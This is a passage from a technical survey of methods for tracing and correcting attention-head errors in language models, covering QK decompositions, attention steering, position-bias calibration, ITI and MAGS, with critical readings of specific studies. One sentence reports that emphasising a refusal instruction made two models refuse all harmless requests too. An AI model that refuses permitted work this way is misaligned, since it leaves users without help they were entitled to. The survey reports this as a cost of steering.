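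When the researchers returned to "Ivory", the strongest pair in the QK attributions was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key at "a". To find out how the Zambia feature got there, they ranked other heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of the Zambian charity and the only earlier word connected with Zambia. One earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", and its OV circuit wrote exactly the Zambia features that the later head responded to.

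The country swaps from the first section tested the query side. Swapping in "Zambia" lowered the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, while other African countries lowered it only to a median of 0.27. "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, lowered it to 0.10, so the effect doesn't depend on the country's name. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places, and many of the head's examples don't fit the pattern or have nothing to do with places.

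The most direct test of the key side would be to remove the Zambia feature at "a" while leaving the text alone, but the paper doesn't report doing this. Changing the country in the text is less direct because it also changes everything else that depends on the country. The evidence for the earlier head is a match between what it writes and what the later head reads, and doesn't include an intervention on the path between them.

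Two other heads in the same study show how explanations from single examples can mislead. One early head attends between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. The feature pairs suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but in tests on different years, it attended strongly only up to 1986. The other, the multiple-choice head, turned out to have the broader function of copying content that the model has marked as relevant, including sentiment labels and details from dialogues. The features that mark such content are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so a wrong option might attract this head through a feature that has nothing to do with correct answers.

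### Decomposing scores without trained features

Training sparse autoencoders for every layer takes a lot of compute, and the autoencoders' errors can hide a cause. Several methods instead take their directions from the head's own weights or from its queries and keys.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, start with the QK matrix and the residual stream vectors of the two tokens. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part has one direction for the query side, $p_k$, one for the key side, $r_k$, and a strength $\sigma_k$. Leaving out the constant divisor, the score becomes

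$$s_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i^\top p_k)\,\sigma_k\,(r_k^\top x_j)$$

with at most 64 terms for a head in GPT-2 small. (An extra coordinate on each vector accounts for the model's biases.) They treat the largest group of terms that sums to zero or less as noise. For example, if the terms are 3, 1.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.5, the last four are noise, and the first two are the signal. Typically 20 terms or fewer remained, often only two or three. The researchers then calculated how much each earlier head had written along those directions.

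They tested this on GPT-2 small using the name task, and the traces generally led to earlier heads that other researchers had already identified. However, the noise rule keeps only positive terms. If a head read the wrong token because something lowered the right token's score, the rule would discard the cause. Decomposing the wrong token's score minus the right token's score would avoid this, because a negative term in the right token's score becomes positive when subtracted.

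*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives reasons to expect these directions to correspond to features. In a toy model whose head had to attend whenever one feature was present in the query and another in the key, the head's main pair of directions lined up with those two features. The paper also proves that the alignment is exact under idealised conditions, in which the features spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features don't interfere with each other too much.

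The researchers couldn't observe the true features in real language models, so they tested whether a few terms account for most of a score, as they should if the directions match features. In Pythia-160M, this pattern emerged during training, and one to four directions were typically enough for the heads in the name task. The pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the directions but kept their strengths. The most important terms often came from the weakest directions, so examining only the strongest ones would often miss them.

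To account for softmax, they decomposed a token's relative attention, which is its score minus the average score of all the other tokens. In the invented example, this is 3 for "Kim" and about 1.7 for "Lee". Both are positive because each average includes the two tokens that score 1, so a positive value doesn't show which token won. Subtracting only Lee's score from Kim's better explains why Kim beat Lee.

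### Removing signals until the attention disappears

Franco and Crovella used this decomposition to look for causes in their 2025 paper on attention-causal communication (ACC). They looked for the fewest earlier components and the fewest directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written along those directions. Their first method approximated softmax linearly and chose the components and directions separately.

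ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, needs only the model, a single prompt and a threshold for the attention weight. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a head and the pair of tokens it attends between.
2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all the earlier components.
3. Combine every component with every direction of the head's QK matrix. Each combination is a candidate signal. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, there are about 9,000 on each side.
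4. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then remove the largest ones in turn, recomputing softmax each time, until the weight falls below the threshold.

Repeating this for each earlier head found produces a graph of components and the signals between them. ACC++ also builds rotary embeddings into the vectors before the analysis, so it can account for position.

The new graphs were much smaller. On the name task, the average number of components fell from 688 to 87 in Gemma-2 2B and from 205 to 85 in GPT-2 small. The average number of connections in Gemma-2 2B fell from 7,086 to 215. The new graphs also overlapped substantially with circuits that other researchers had found by patching. Removing some of the signals often changed the model's performance while barely altering the residual stream.

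To test whether the signals were interpretable, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from texts where it was strong, then checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. In Gemma, then, the method can often show which direction caused the attention but not what that direction represents.

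The signals also varied between prompts for the same task. In GPT-2, they depended strongly on the order of the names, and in Pythia on smaller changes in wording. An explanation of one wrong answer may therefore not apply when the question is rephrased.

ACC++ explains why a head attended to a token, but not necessarily why it preferred that token to the right one. In the invented example, removing the "name" signal from the query would lower Kim's score to 1.5 and Lee's to 0.5. If the other two tokens still scored 1, Kim's weight would fall from 0.71 to about 0.39. That could take it below a threshold, but Kim would still outscore Lee. Anyone using ACC++ should therefore also record the right token's weight after each removal.

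### Contrastive covariance

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property that a person suspects of guiding the attention. The method needs many examples of a query $q$ with two kinds of keys: $k^+$, which matches the query on this property, and $k^-$, which doesn't. Everything else should stay the same on average. The researchers multiply each query by each key to form a matrix, average the matrices for both kinds, and subtract:

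$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,{k^+}^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,{k^-}^\top\big]$$

Anything unrelated to the property contributes equally to both averages, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. A singular value decomposition of the difference then gives the number of directions that represent the property, and the directions themselves, in the queries and in the keys.

The researchers first tested the method on a small head trained on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. It found the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough room to represent the properties separately. Swapping the relevant parts of two tokens' keys moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect.

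They then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up a single direction. Swapping these directions between tokens moved much, but not all, of the attention, so the heads were also using something else.

The experiment most relevant to diagnosis used lists of nine objects in labelled boxes. A head can find the right box by its order in the list or by the object's identity, two of the mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had separated. Order took up two or three dimensions, and identity nine or ten. Swapping both the order and identity components between two boxes moved most of the attention. The researchers could then split a query into parts for order, identity and everything else, and calculate how much each part added to every box's score.

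In one example, the order part gave some of its score to a wrong box, B, and the identity part gave some to another wrong box, A. Lee and colleagues point out that such mistakes can go unnoticed after softmax. A head may therefore give some score to wrong tokens even when its attention looks correct, and a slightly longer list or a more similar object might be enough to make it attend to one of them.

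The main drawback is that researchers have to think of the property first. If a head attends to the wrong box because of, say, punctuation, the method will only show that order and identity don't explain the whole score. If the two properties share any directions, the split between them also depends on which one the researchers remove first.

### Models with fewer connections to explain

Another approach is to change the model so there is less to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. The probability that it opens depends on the query and the key. An open gate leaves the attention weight unchanged, and a closed one sets it to zero. They then continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to use as few connections as possible while keeping the loss within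 a fixed limit.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo 0.44%. The target losses were slightly higher than the original ones (3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo). On a task that required copying a letter, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Explaining 90% of an edge in an attribution graph took, on average, 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads.

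With so few connections, it is feasible to work out why a head attended to a particular token. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Features for words in quotation marks or brackets mainly determined these heads' queries, and features for "opposite" and "large" determined their keys. Draye and colleagues say this agrees with Kamath and colleagues' findings, but the match is loose because the "opposite" features that mattered for a similar French prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku were on the query side.

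The sparse model is a different model from the one being diagnosed, and training it may have removed the fault or given the same wrong answer a new cause. It is useful for diagnosis only if it makes the same mistake on the same matched pair, and even then it can only suggest a feature pair to test in the original model. The experiments also used short texts, 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so they don't show whether the method would simplify errors that appear only in long texts.

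## Correcting attention without explaining the fault

Tracing a wrong score to a pair of features takes a lot of work, and the result may hold for only one prompt. Someone who just needs the right output can instead change the model's attention or activations while it runs, which researchers call steering. In the invented example, adding 3 to Lee's score may well correct the answer, but the "hospital" feature that raised Kim's score would still be there.

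### Raising the weight on marked text

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach) for users who want to emphasise part of a prompt, such as an instruction. The user marks the important tokens. In selected heads, the program then multiplies the attention weight of every unmarked token by a small number $\alpha$, normally 0.01, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 again:

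$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if token } j \text{ is marked} \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $C_i$ is the sum of the weights before rescaling. Only the ratios between weights matter, so this has the same effect as multiplying the marked tokens' weights by 100, or adding about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) to their scores. In general, if the marked tokens have a combined weight of $p$, adding a constant $B$ to their scores changes it to

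$$p' = \frac{p\,e^B}{p\,e^B + 1 - p}$$

| Constant added to the scores | Multiplier | Weight if it was 1% | If it was 5% | If it was 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 2% | 10% | 46% |
| 3.0 | 20 | 17% | 51% | 90% |
| 4.6 | 100 | 50% | 84% | 98% |

To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, and kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so this search takes about a million runs per task, but it only has to be done once per model. They then tested PASTA on four tasks: producing output in the JSON data format, changing pronouns, naming a person's occupation, and using a new fact that replaced an old one. The table shows the average scores.

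| Method | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 67.3 | 45.0 |
| Prompt with three worked examples | 73.5 | 59.7 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on the other three tasks | 85.9 | 77.8 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks | 95.5 | 85.2 |

These gains are large, whereas putting asterisks around the important text made both models worse on average. Despite the average gains, GPT-J with heads chosen on all four tasks wrote valid JSON 91.5% of the time, but the JSON contained the right occupation only 18.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the plain prompt. Rewording the instruction raised occupation accuracy to 68.1%.

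Steering every head at once gave worse results on the JSON task than not steering. Zhang and colleagues think this amplified the marked text and weakened other information the model needed. Attention sinks may also have contributed. In the five-token example of a head with a sink, marking a token that doesn't match the query would raise that token's attention weight from 0.007 to 0.40, so a head that was correctly inactive would write to the residual stream.

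PASTA makes sense as a remedy when a model fails because it attends too little to the marked text, but people can apply it without checking whether a given error has this cause. Its head search selects heads that improve the output when steered, and these may not be the heads that caused the error.

### Spotlight, InstABoost and SEKA

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) steers all heads, but only by as much as each seems to need. It measures the total attention weight $\psi$ on the marked text at each query position. If $\psi$ is below a target, normally 0.1, it adds $\log(0.1/\psi)$ to the marked tokens' scores. For example, a weight of 0.04 rises to 0.094, slightly below the target because the weights must still sum to 1. A weight of 0.12 stays the same.

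Spotlight works without a head search. It helped all seven models tested to follow verifiable instructions, such as writing more than 400 words. Qwen2.5 7B followed every instruction in 47% of prompts without steering, 50% with PASTA and 54% with Spotlight. On questions with ten paragraphs of source material, Spotlight raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match accuracy from 54% to 59%. For this test, however, the researchers marked the facts needed for the answer, and a person with a real question often doesn't know which facts those are.

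Spotlight at least measures whether the marked text receives little attention, but it applies the same target to every head. Some heads have a normal function unrelated to instructions, so a low weight on the marked text in those heads is not a fault.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) proposes an even simpler method, InstABoost, which adds the same constant to the instruction's scores in every head. Its theory treats the instruction and the rest of the prompt as competing sets of rules. Raising the instruction's scores makes it harder for other text to override it, but too large a constant suppresses details that the model needs for a relevant answer. The table shows the paper's success rates for each method on four types of task, using Llama 3 8B.

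| Type of task | Instruction only | PASTA | Spotlight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 69% | 82% | 93% | 88% |
| Adopting a persona | 86% | 89% | 79% | 93% |
| Answering questions | 63% | 56% | 58% | 63% |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64% | 58% | 58% | 62% |

Steering helped most when the instruction concerned the style of the answer. On the last two types, no method beat simply including the instruction, although differences of a few points are within the margin of error. Too much attention to an instruction can also make the model ignore the question. When a model under strong Spotlight steering was told to answer sadly and asked how it defines art, it described its sadness and never mentioned art.

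All these methods change the attention weights or scores directly, which doesn't work with standard FlashAttention because it never stores the full table of weights. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid this problem by editing the marked tokens' keys before the head computes any scores. In simplified form, their method, SEKA, replaces each marked key $k_j$ with

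$$k_j' = k_j + g P k_j$$

where $g$ sets the strength and $P$ keeps only the part of the key that lies along certain directions. They learn these directions from synthetic prompts that pair the same passage with a relevant or an irrelevant question, and steer only heads whose keys differ enough between the two.

On prompts where a new fact replaced an old one, Qwen3-4B preferred the new fact 45% of the time without steering, 97% with PASTA and 99% with SEKA. Most of SEKA's gain doesn't depend on its learned directions, because replacing them with random ones in the same heads still gave 95%. Random directions probably work here because a random projection on average enlarges a token's existing score, which is enough if the score is already positive. The learned directions matter more in Gemma3-12B, which preferred the new fact 45% of the time without steering, 63% with random directions and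 99% with the learned ones.

### Subtracting position bias

Calibration methods try to remove a preference for certain positions, so nobody has to mark the important text. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, gave the model Vicuna 7B a question and up to 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Documents at the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled them. They modelled the attention to a document at position $k$ as

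$$\text{attention} = \text{relevance of the document} + \text{bias of position } k + \text{noise}$$

The method estimates the bias by putting a meaningless dummy document at each position and recording how much attention it receives. Subtracting this from the attention a real document receives at the same position gives an estimate of the real document's relevance, up to a constant. Suppose the first document receives 0.20 and the tenth 0.08, while the dummy receives 0.18 and 0.03 in those positions. The calibrated values are 0.02 and 0.05, so the tenth document now ranks above the first.

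Hsieh and colleagues placed the right document in the middle of 20 and measured how often different methods ranked it in the top three. Ordinary attention did so 21% of the time, and calibrated attention did so 68% of the time. Asking the model whether each document was relevant worked 40% of the time, and ranking documents by how well they predicted the question worked 58% of the time. The researchers then used the calibrated values to redistribute attention while the model wrote its answer, which improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

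Their model of attention is only approximate. A document that received more attention than another at one position also did so at a second position in 72% of cases. They also tried a version in which position multiplies the attention weight, which is the effect of adding a constant to the score. It fitted about as well (a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.76), so the data don't show how position acts on attention. Calibration also doesn't show whether the bias comes from the causal mask, the position encoding, the training data or something else.

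It can also miss position bias that doesn't appear in the attention weights. In the earlier two-layer example, equalising the last token's attention would change nothing. Finally, a preference for some positions can be useful, such as for finding the latest "write" in a flip-flop string.

*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) adapts Hsieh and colleagues' method to embedding models, which turn a whole document into one vector for use in search. According to the paper, the original method needs one run for each position, while the new version needs two runs in total. The new version divides the text into blocks and gives each block the same total attention, but keeps the proportions of attention within each block. This is reasonable if every part of a document should count equally, but it would be a poor way to answer a question from one relevant passage.

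*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) adds a setting for the strength of the correction. It reports better retrieval of information from later parts of a text, with almost no effect on search in general. On unshuffled texts, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 62.36 to 62.21–62.35 in one model and from 60.59 to 59.87–60.32 in another, depending on the version.

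*Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) applies calibration to a model that must pick the correct image out of four. Choosing the image with the most attention was correct 42% of the time. Correcting for a fixed preference in the attention raised this to 64%. The full method, which also corrects the model's output for position bias, reached 71%.

Similar methods could reduce the weight on attention sinks instead. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports a moderate weakening of this kind, which carries the same risk as calibration because the heads may depend on what the correction removes.

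### Shifting what heads write

Another family of methods leaves a head's attention weights alone and changes its output. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, ITI, in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful. They started from the finding that simple classifiers reading LLaMA-7B's internal activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model itself gave true answers.

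The method needs questions with answers labelled true or false. The researchers used 5,918 such pairs, although they report that as few as 40 samples can be enough. They trained a separate classifier on each head's output at the last token. Many were no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They selected the heads with the most accurate classifiers and found a direction $\theta$ in each head's output that separates true from false answers. While the model writes, they shift each selected head along its direction:

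$$o_i' = W_O\Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The added term is the same for every token, regardless of which tokens the head attends to. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. A stronger shift can make answers less helpful, since a model can avoid false statements by declining to comment.

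The case for ITI rests on the idea that the model represents the truth internally but fails to use it. The classifier's accuracy shows that a head's output correlates with truth, and the improved answers show that shifting that output affects what the model writes. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads had attended to the wrong tokens, attended to the right ones too late, or had no part in the error. Li, Patel and colleagues say they don't claim to understand what the shift does mechanistically.

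### Manifold-Guided Attention Steering

A constant shift isn't well suited to long calculations, where most steps may be right and only one wrong. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, therefore try to detect when a head's output is drifting towards an error, and correct it only then. Their method, MAGS, learns from solutions that the model has written itself:

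1. Sample up to eight solutions to each training problem, and keep the problems with at least one right and one wrong solution.
2. For each head, average its output over all tokens of the right solutions and over all tokens of the wrong ones, and subtract the first average from the second. Both come from the same problem, so the topic and difficulty mostly cancel.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of these differences across problems. They form the rows of a matrix $B$.
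4. Calculate $\mu$, the head's average output over all right solutions.

When the model solves a new problem, the detector measures how far the head's current output $a$ is from $\mu$ along those directions:

$$d = \lVert B(a - \mu) \rVert^2$$

If $d$ exceeds a threshold, the program removes some or all of that deviation:

$$a' = a - \alpha B^\top B (a - \mu)$$

Suppose a head's output has only two coordinates, the average for correct solutions is (1, 1), and errors differ from it along the first coordinate. If the current output is (4, 3), then $d$ is 3², or 9. With a threshold of 4 and $\alpha = 1$, the correction changes the output to (1, 3). The second coordinate stays the same because it has no known link to errors.

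The detector is not very selective. Its threshold is a percentile of $d$ in correct solutions, so it also triggers on some tokens in those solutions. With the 95th percentile, for instance, it would trigger on one in 20. Because $d$ is a squared distance, the detector also triggers when the output deviates in the opposite direction from typical errors.

The researchers tested detection on whole solutions from Llama 3.1 8B. They singled out heads with an AUROC above 0.65, meaning that a random wrong solution scored higher than a random right one more than 65% of the time. This is better than chance but far from reliable. Because the labels cover whole solutions, the test also doesn't show that the detector triggers at the step where the error occurs.

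The table compares MAGS with ITI, which the researchers retrained on right and wrong solutions. The first two benchmarks are maths problems and the other two are programming tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | ITI | MAGS | Gemma 4 E4B, no steering | ITI | MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 53.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
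| GSM8K | 86.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 57.3 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 60.4 |
| MBPP | 56.2 | 54.8 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 | 60.4 |

MAGS improved on the unsteered model in all eight comparisons, but most of the gains are small. For Gemma, the 95% confidence intervals with and without MAGS overlap on every benchmark. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the gain is about seven problems. Llama's 53.0% on MATH-500 is also the best result from six combinations of settings, four of which scored between 49.2% and 50.2%. The other methods' figures are also their best, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the comparison with no steering.

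MAGS doesn't alter the steered head's attention weights, but it can change which tokens later heads attend to. In two example problems, certain tokens received more attention for the rest of the solution after a correction. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues suggest that this keeps the model reasoning correctly. They didn't test whether the new attention caused the better answers or investigate why the head's output had drifted. A head may drift because it read the wrong token, or because an earlier layer had already made the mistake and the head passed it on.

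### The case for unexplained corrections

The best argument for these methods is that people can judge them by their results. Someone who needs valid JSON can count how often the steered model produces it with the right content, without knowing which features determine the attention scores. Current explanations are also often incomplete. For example, ACC++ found many uninterpretable signals in Gemma-2 2B.

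Steering can also work when the user doesn't know the cause, because adding a constant to the right token's score can counteract dilution, position bias or a misleading feature at another token. None of the methods retrains the model, and some hardly slow it down. In Li, Niu and colleagues' measurements on prompts of about 4,400 tokens, SEKA added 0.03 seconds to a 0.55-second run. PASTA added 1.03 seconds and nearly doubled peak memory use when processing ten prompts at a time.

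### What they cost

The time saved by not explaining a fault may be spent on tuning the correction. In the MAGS experiments on MATH-500, accuracy with ITI ranged from 21.4% to 49.8% depending on the number of heads and the strength of the shift, compared with 47.8% without steering. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that PASTA's recommended strength made a model worse at following instructions. The heads in that test were chosen using only a few examples, which may partly explain the result.

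A correction can also damage answers that were right before. ITI lowered Gemma's score on HumanEval by almost ten percentage points. When Venkateswaran and Contractor used PASTA to emphasise an instruction to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused all the harmless ones too.

Methods that rely on marked text fail if the wrong text is marked. If a user marks "Kim" instead of "Lee" and the program adds 3 to Kim's score, the attention weight on "Kim" rises from 0.71 to 0.98. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of marking unimportant or malicious text to future work. Marking too much text can also fail. With 30 passages, Li, Niu and colleagues could improve answers from the middle of the text by marking roughly the middle two-thirds, but marking every passage could make the neglect of the middle slightly worse.

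Settings that work for one model or task may not work for another. PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's score on changing pronouns from 71.8 to 96.4 in the original study. On a similar test with Gemma3-12B, Li, Niu and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 93.9 to 68.5, even though they reported the best of three configurations. MAGS needs a new set of right and wrong solutions for each kind of task, and its developers don't know how well the directions transfer, even from arithmetic to symbolic reasoning. Anyone who adopts such a correction should test it on their own model and tasks, including prompts that the model already answers correctly, and compare it with simpler changes such as rewording the instruction or moving the relevant passage.

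## What a successful or failed correction shows about the cause

A correction can work without acting on the cause of the error, yet researchers often locate a component, change it, and take the improved answer as confirmation that the component was the cause. A correction aimed at the real cause can also fail because other components keep producing the same error.

### Correcting an answer without touching the cause

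In the invented example of the doctor and the porter, suppose the head adds 1.4 to the logit difference between "Lee" and "Kim" when it attends to "Lee", and subtracts 0.9 when it attends to "Kim". If the rest of the model adds 0.5, the total is +1.9 in a correct run and −0.4 in a faulty one. There are three ways to fix the answer without correcting the head's fault.

A correction can fix the output without fixing the attention, for example by compensating later in the network. If someone makes a later MLP layer add 2.3 to the logit difference, the total returns to +1.9, but the head still attends to "Kim", as its attention weights would show.

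A correction can also succeed by overriding the decision. Adding 10 to the logit of "Lee" brings the total to +9.6, so the model will say "Lee" wherever the head attends, even in a text where Kim is the doctor. Testing such texts exposes the override.

A patch can also copy the answer itself from a correct run. Near the end of the network in the correct run, the vector at the last position already favours "Lee", so copying it repairs the answer whatever caused the error. To check for this, a researcher can copy the vector from a run in which the doctor is called Ann. If the model now answers "Ann", the patch carried the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a similar check by changing a food in their second prompt to "cod". Back-patching avoids this problem by staying within one run.

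### Swapping attention to repair "9.8 or 9.11"

Some language models answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studies this error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it depends on the prompt format. The model always answered wrongly when the prompt began with "Q:" and ended with "A:", but always correctly when the prompt was the plain question followed by "Answer:".

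Sandoval copied the full output of layers between 20 and 30 from the correct run into the faulty one, and the model wrote gibberish. Copying only the attention part of layer 10 repaired the answer in all 1,000 runs. Copying the attention part of layer 9 or 11 did not repair it, and neither did copying layer 10's MLP output. Copying layer 10's attention part from the faulty run into the correct one produced the error in all 1,000 runs.

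The study also shows that a visible difference in attention may not be the cause of an error. Format tokens, such as headers and markers, accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in the failing formats and 59.4% in the working one, so they seemed to be drawing attention away from the numbers. But the error remained when Sandoval varied their share between 40% and 60%. That range includes the working format's 59.4%, so the larger share probably did not cause the error by itself. The reverse test would raise the share to 75.6% in the working format and check whether the error appears.

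The two swaps suggest that layer 10's attention carries the difference between the formats. A patch that only compensated for a fault elsewhere would be less likely to create the error when reversed. However, the patch may have copied the answer from the working run, since both runs ask the same question. The working run's attention could carry a sound way of comparing the numbers or just a preference for the first one. Swapping in attention from "Which is bigger: 9.11 or 9.8?" would help distinguish these, because the right answer then comes second.

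It is also unclear whether Sandoval replaced the attention layer's output, as described in the main text, or its attention weights, as described in an appendix. Only replacing the weights would show that the heads had read from the wrong tokens, since the output also depends on the values. The prompts also differ in length, so the same position may hold different tokens in the two runs.

### What 1,000 identical runs can show

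The 1,000 successes amount to little more than one observation. Every run used the same prompt, a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0, which means the model always chose its most likely next token, so every run should give the same answer. The paper's confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% therefore doesn't apply to other questions.

Some reported figures are hard to reconcile with this setup. The paper gives the chat format an error rate of 95% in one place and 100% in another. For other models, it reports rates such as 85% from ten runs each, although ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. An appendix presents a prompt with "Q:" and "A:" as the version the model always answers correctly.

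Testing different numbers is more informative than repeating runs on the same ones, and Sandoval tried five pairs. The model made no errors in either format on three of them (8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, 3.4 and 3.25). It made errors on 9.8 and 9.11 and on 10.9 and 10.11, and the swap fixed only the first of these pairs. Sandoval claims success on 80% of the pairs, but the table supports only one repair out of the two pairs that needed it. For the pair that wasn't fixed, the answer in the plain format was also unclear, so there may have been no working attention to copy.

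### Even and odd heads

The paper claims that layer 10's even-numbered heads compare numbers and its odd-numbered heads do not. It reports that any eight of the 16 even heads repair the answer, while seven even heads, or any number of odd ones, never do. But the introduction says that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset works even partially. One figure shows every even head succeeding alone, while a table lists a 0% success rate for single heads. Testing every combination as described, 50 times each, would take about 6.6 million runs, but the paper reports more than 3,000 trials and four to five hours of computing time.

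Sandoval explains the threshold of eight heads by arguing that the comparison needs five features, each even-numbered head supplies two or three of them, and seven heads can guarantee only four. This can't be the whole explanation, because if each feature comes from at least one head, then five well-chosen heads supply all five, and some sets of seven should work.

A head's number is only its place in the model's matrices, and the transformer's equations don't treat even and odd numbers differently. The way Llama groups its heads doesn't explain the claimed split either. In the 8B model, each block of four neighbouring heads shares one set of keys and values, so every block contains two even heads and two odd ones that read the same keys. The 32 heads form eight blocks, but this doesn't explain the threshold, since eight even heads can come from as few as four blocks. It would be worth ruling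 out a mistake in how the experiment's code numbers the heads before accepting that the model organises them this way.

### Rival accounts of the same error

Sandoval describes a different explanation, proposed by Transluce, a research organisation that built a tool for inspecting and steering neurons. Its researchers found that the question activated neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Turning these neurons down reduced the error rate by 21%.

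Neither intervention's success rules out the other account, and both accounts may be partly right. Layer 10's attention could influence which neurons respond later, or the two interventions could be separate ways of changing the same answer. Sandoval also cites evidence that language models represent numbers digit by digit, which could explain why they confuse decimals but not why the format matters.

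Sandoval also tried steering eight neurons that were more active in the failing chat format. This corrected nothing, which Sandoval takes as strong evidence that the components for right and wrong answers are too entangled to separate. But the swap at layer 10 reportedly repaired the error, so the failure shows only that steering these eight neurons this way was not enough.

### One correction, five models

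In their study of sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues much more carefully tested the link between finding a fault and correcting it. They had models calculate determinants of 4×4 matrices and solve integrals by parts. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus, did the remaining arithmetic correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83.

The researchers collected 3,253 cases from five models, including correct solutions for comparison. They used 1,000 to choose the layers and set the criteria, and kept 2,253 for the final tests. For each case, they replayed the model's own solution up to the sign and measured the written sign's lead over the other sign, in logits. They published their predictions and pass marks for each model before measuring its held-out cases. Twenty-three of the 29 scored predictions passed, including predictions that the correction would fail on Phi-4. Four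 of the six misses came from Gemma, where the layers they had committed to were not the strongest.

For the correction, they took the direction $\hat{d}$ that separates minus from plus in the model's output weights. They then changed the output $h$ of two late MLP layers:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the part of the layer's output that lies along the direction. The strongest setting, $\alpha = 3$, reverses that part and doubles its size. The table compares how often the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network with how often the correction flipped a wrongly written minus in held-out cases.

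| Model | Determinants: late peak | Determinants: flipped | Integrals: late peak | Integrals: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 41% | 70% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 24% | 100% | 40% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 95% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 97% | 93% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 4% | 100% | 4% |

A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 errors across both batches, so the effect was specific to the sign direction. But in Llama's determinants, the correction also turned 131 of 138 correct minuses into pluses, while leaving all 72 correct pluses alone. It overrides minus signs whether they are right or wrong, and it repairs these errors because they are minuses. It was even less specific in Mistral, where it broke 42 of 53 correct pluses. The researchers scored only the sign in these tests, not whether the model reached the right final answer.

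They also tried copying the average output of one late layer from correct runs into failing ones, which corrected 27 of 189 errors in Llama. When they used only donor runs with the same written sign as the error, the number fell to 8. Most of the apparent repair had therefore come from the mix of signs among the donors, not from anything that made their solutions correct.

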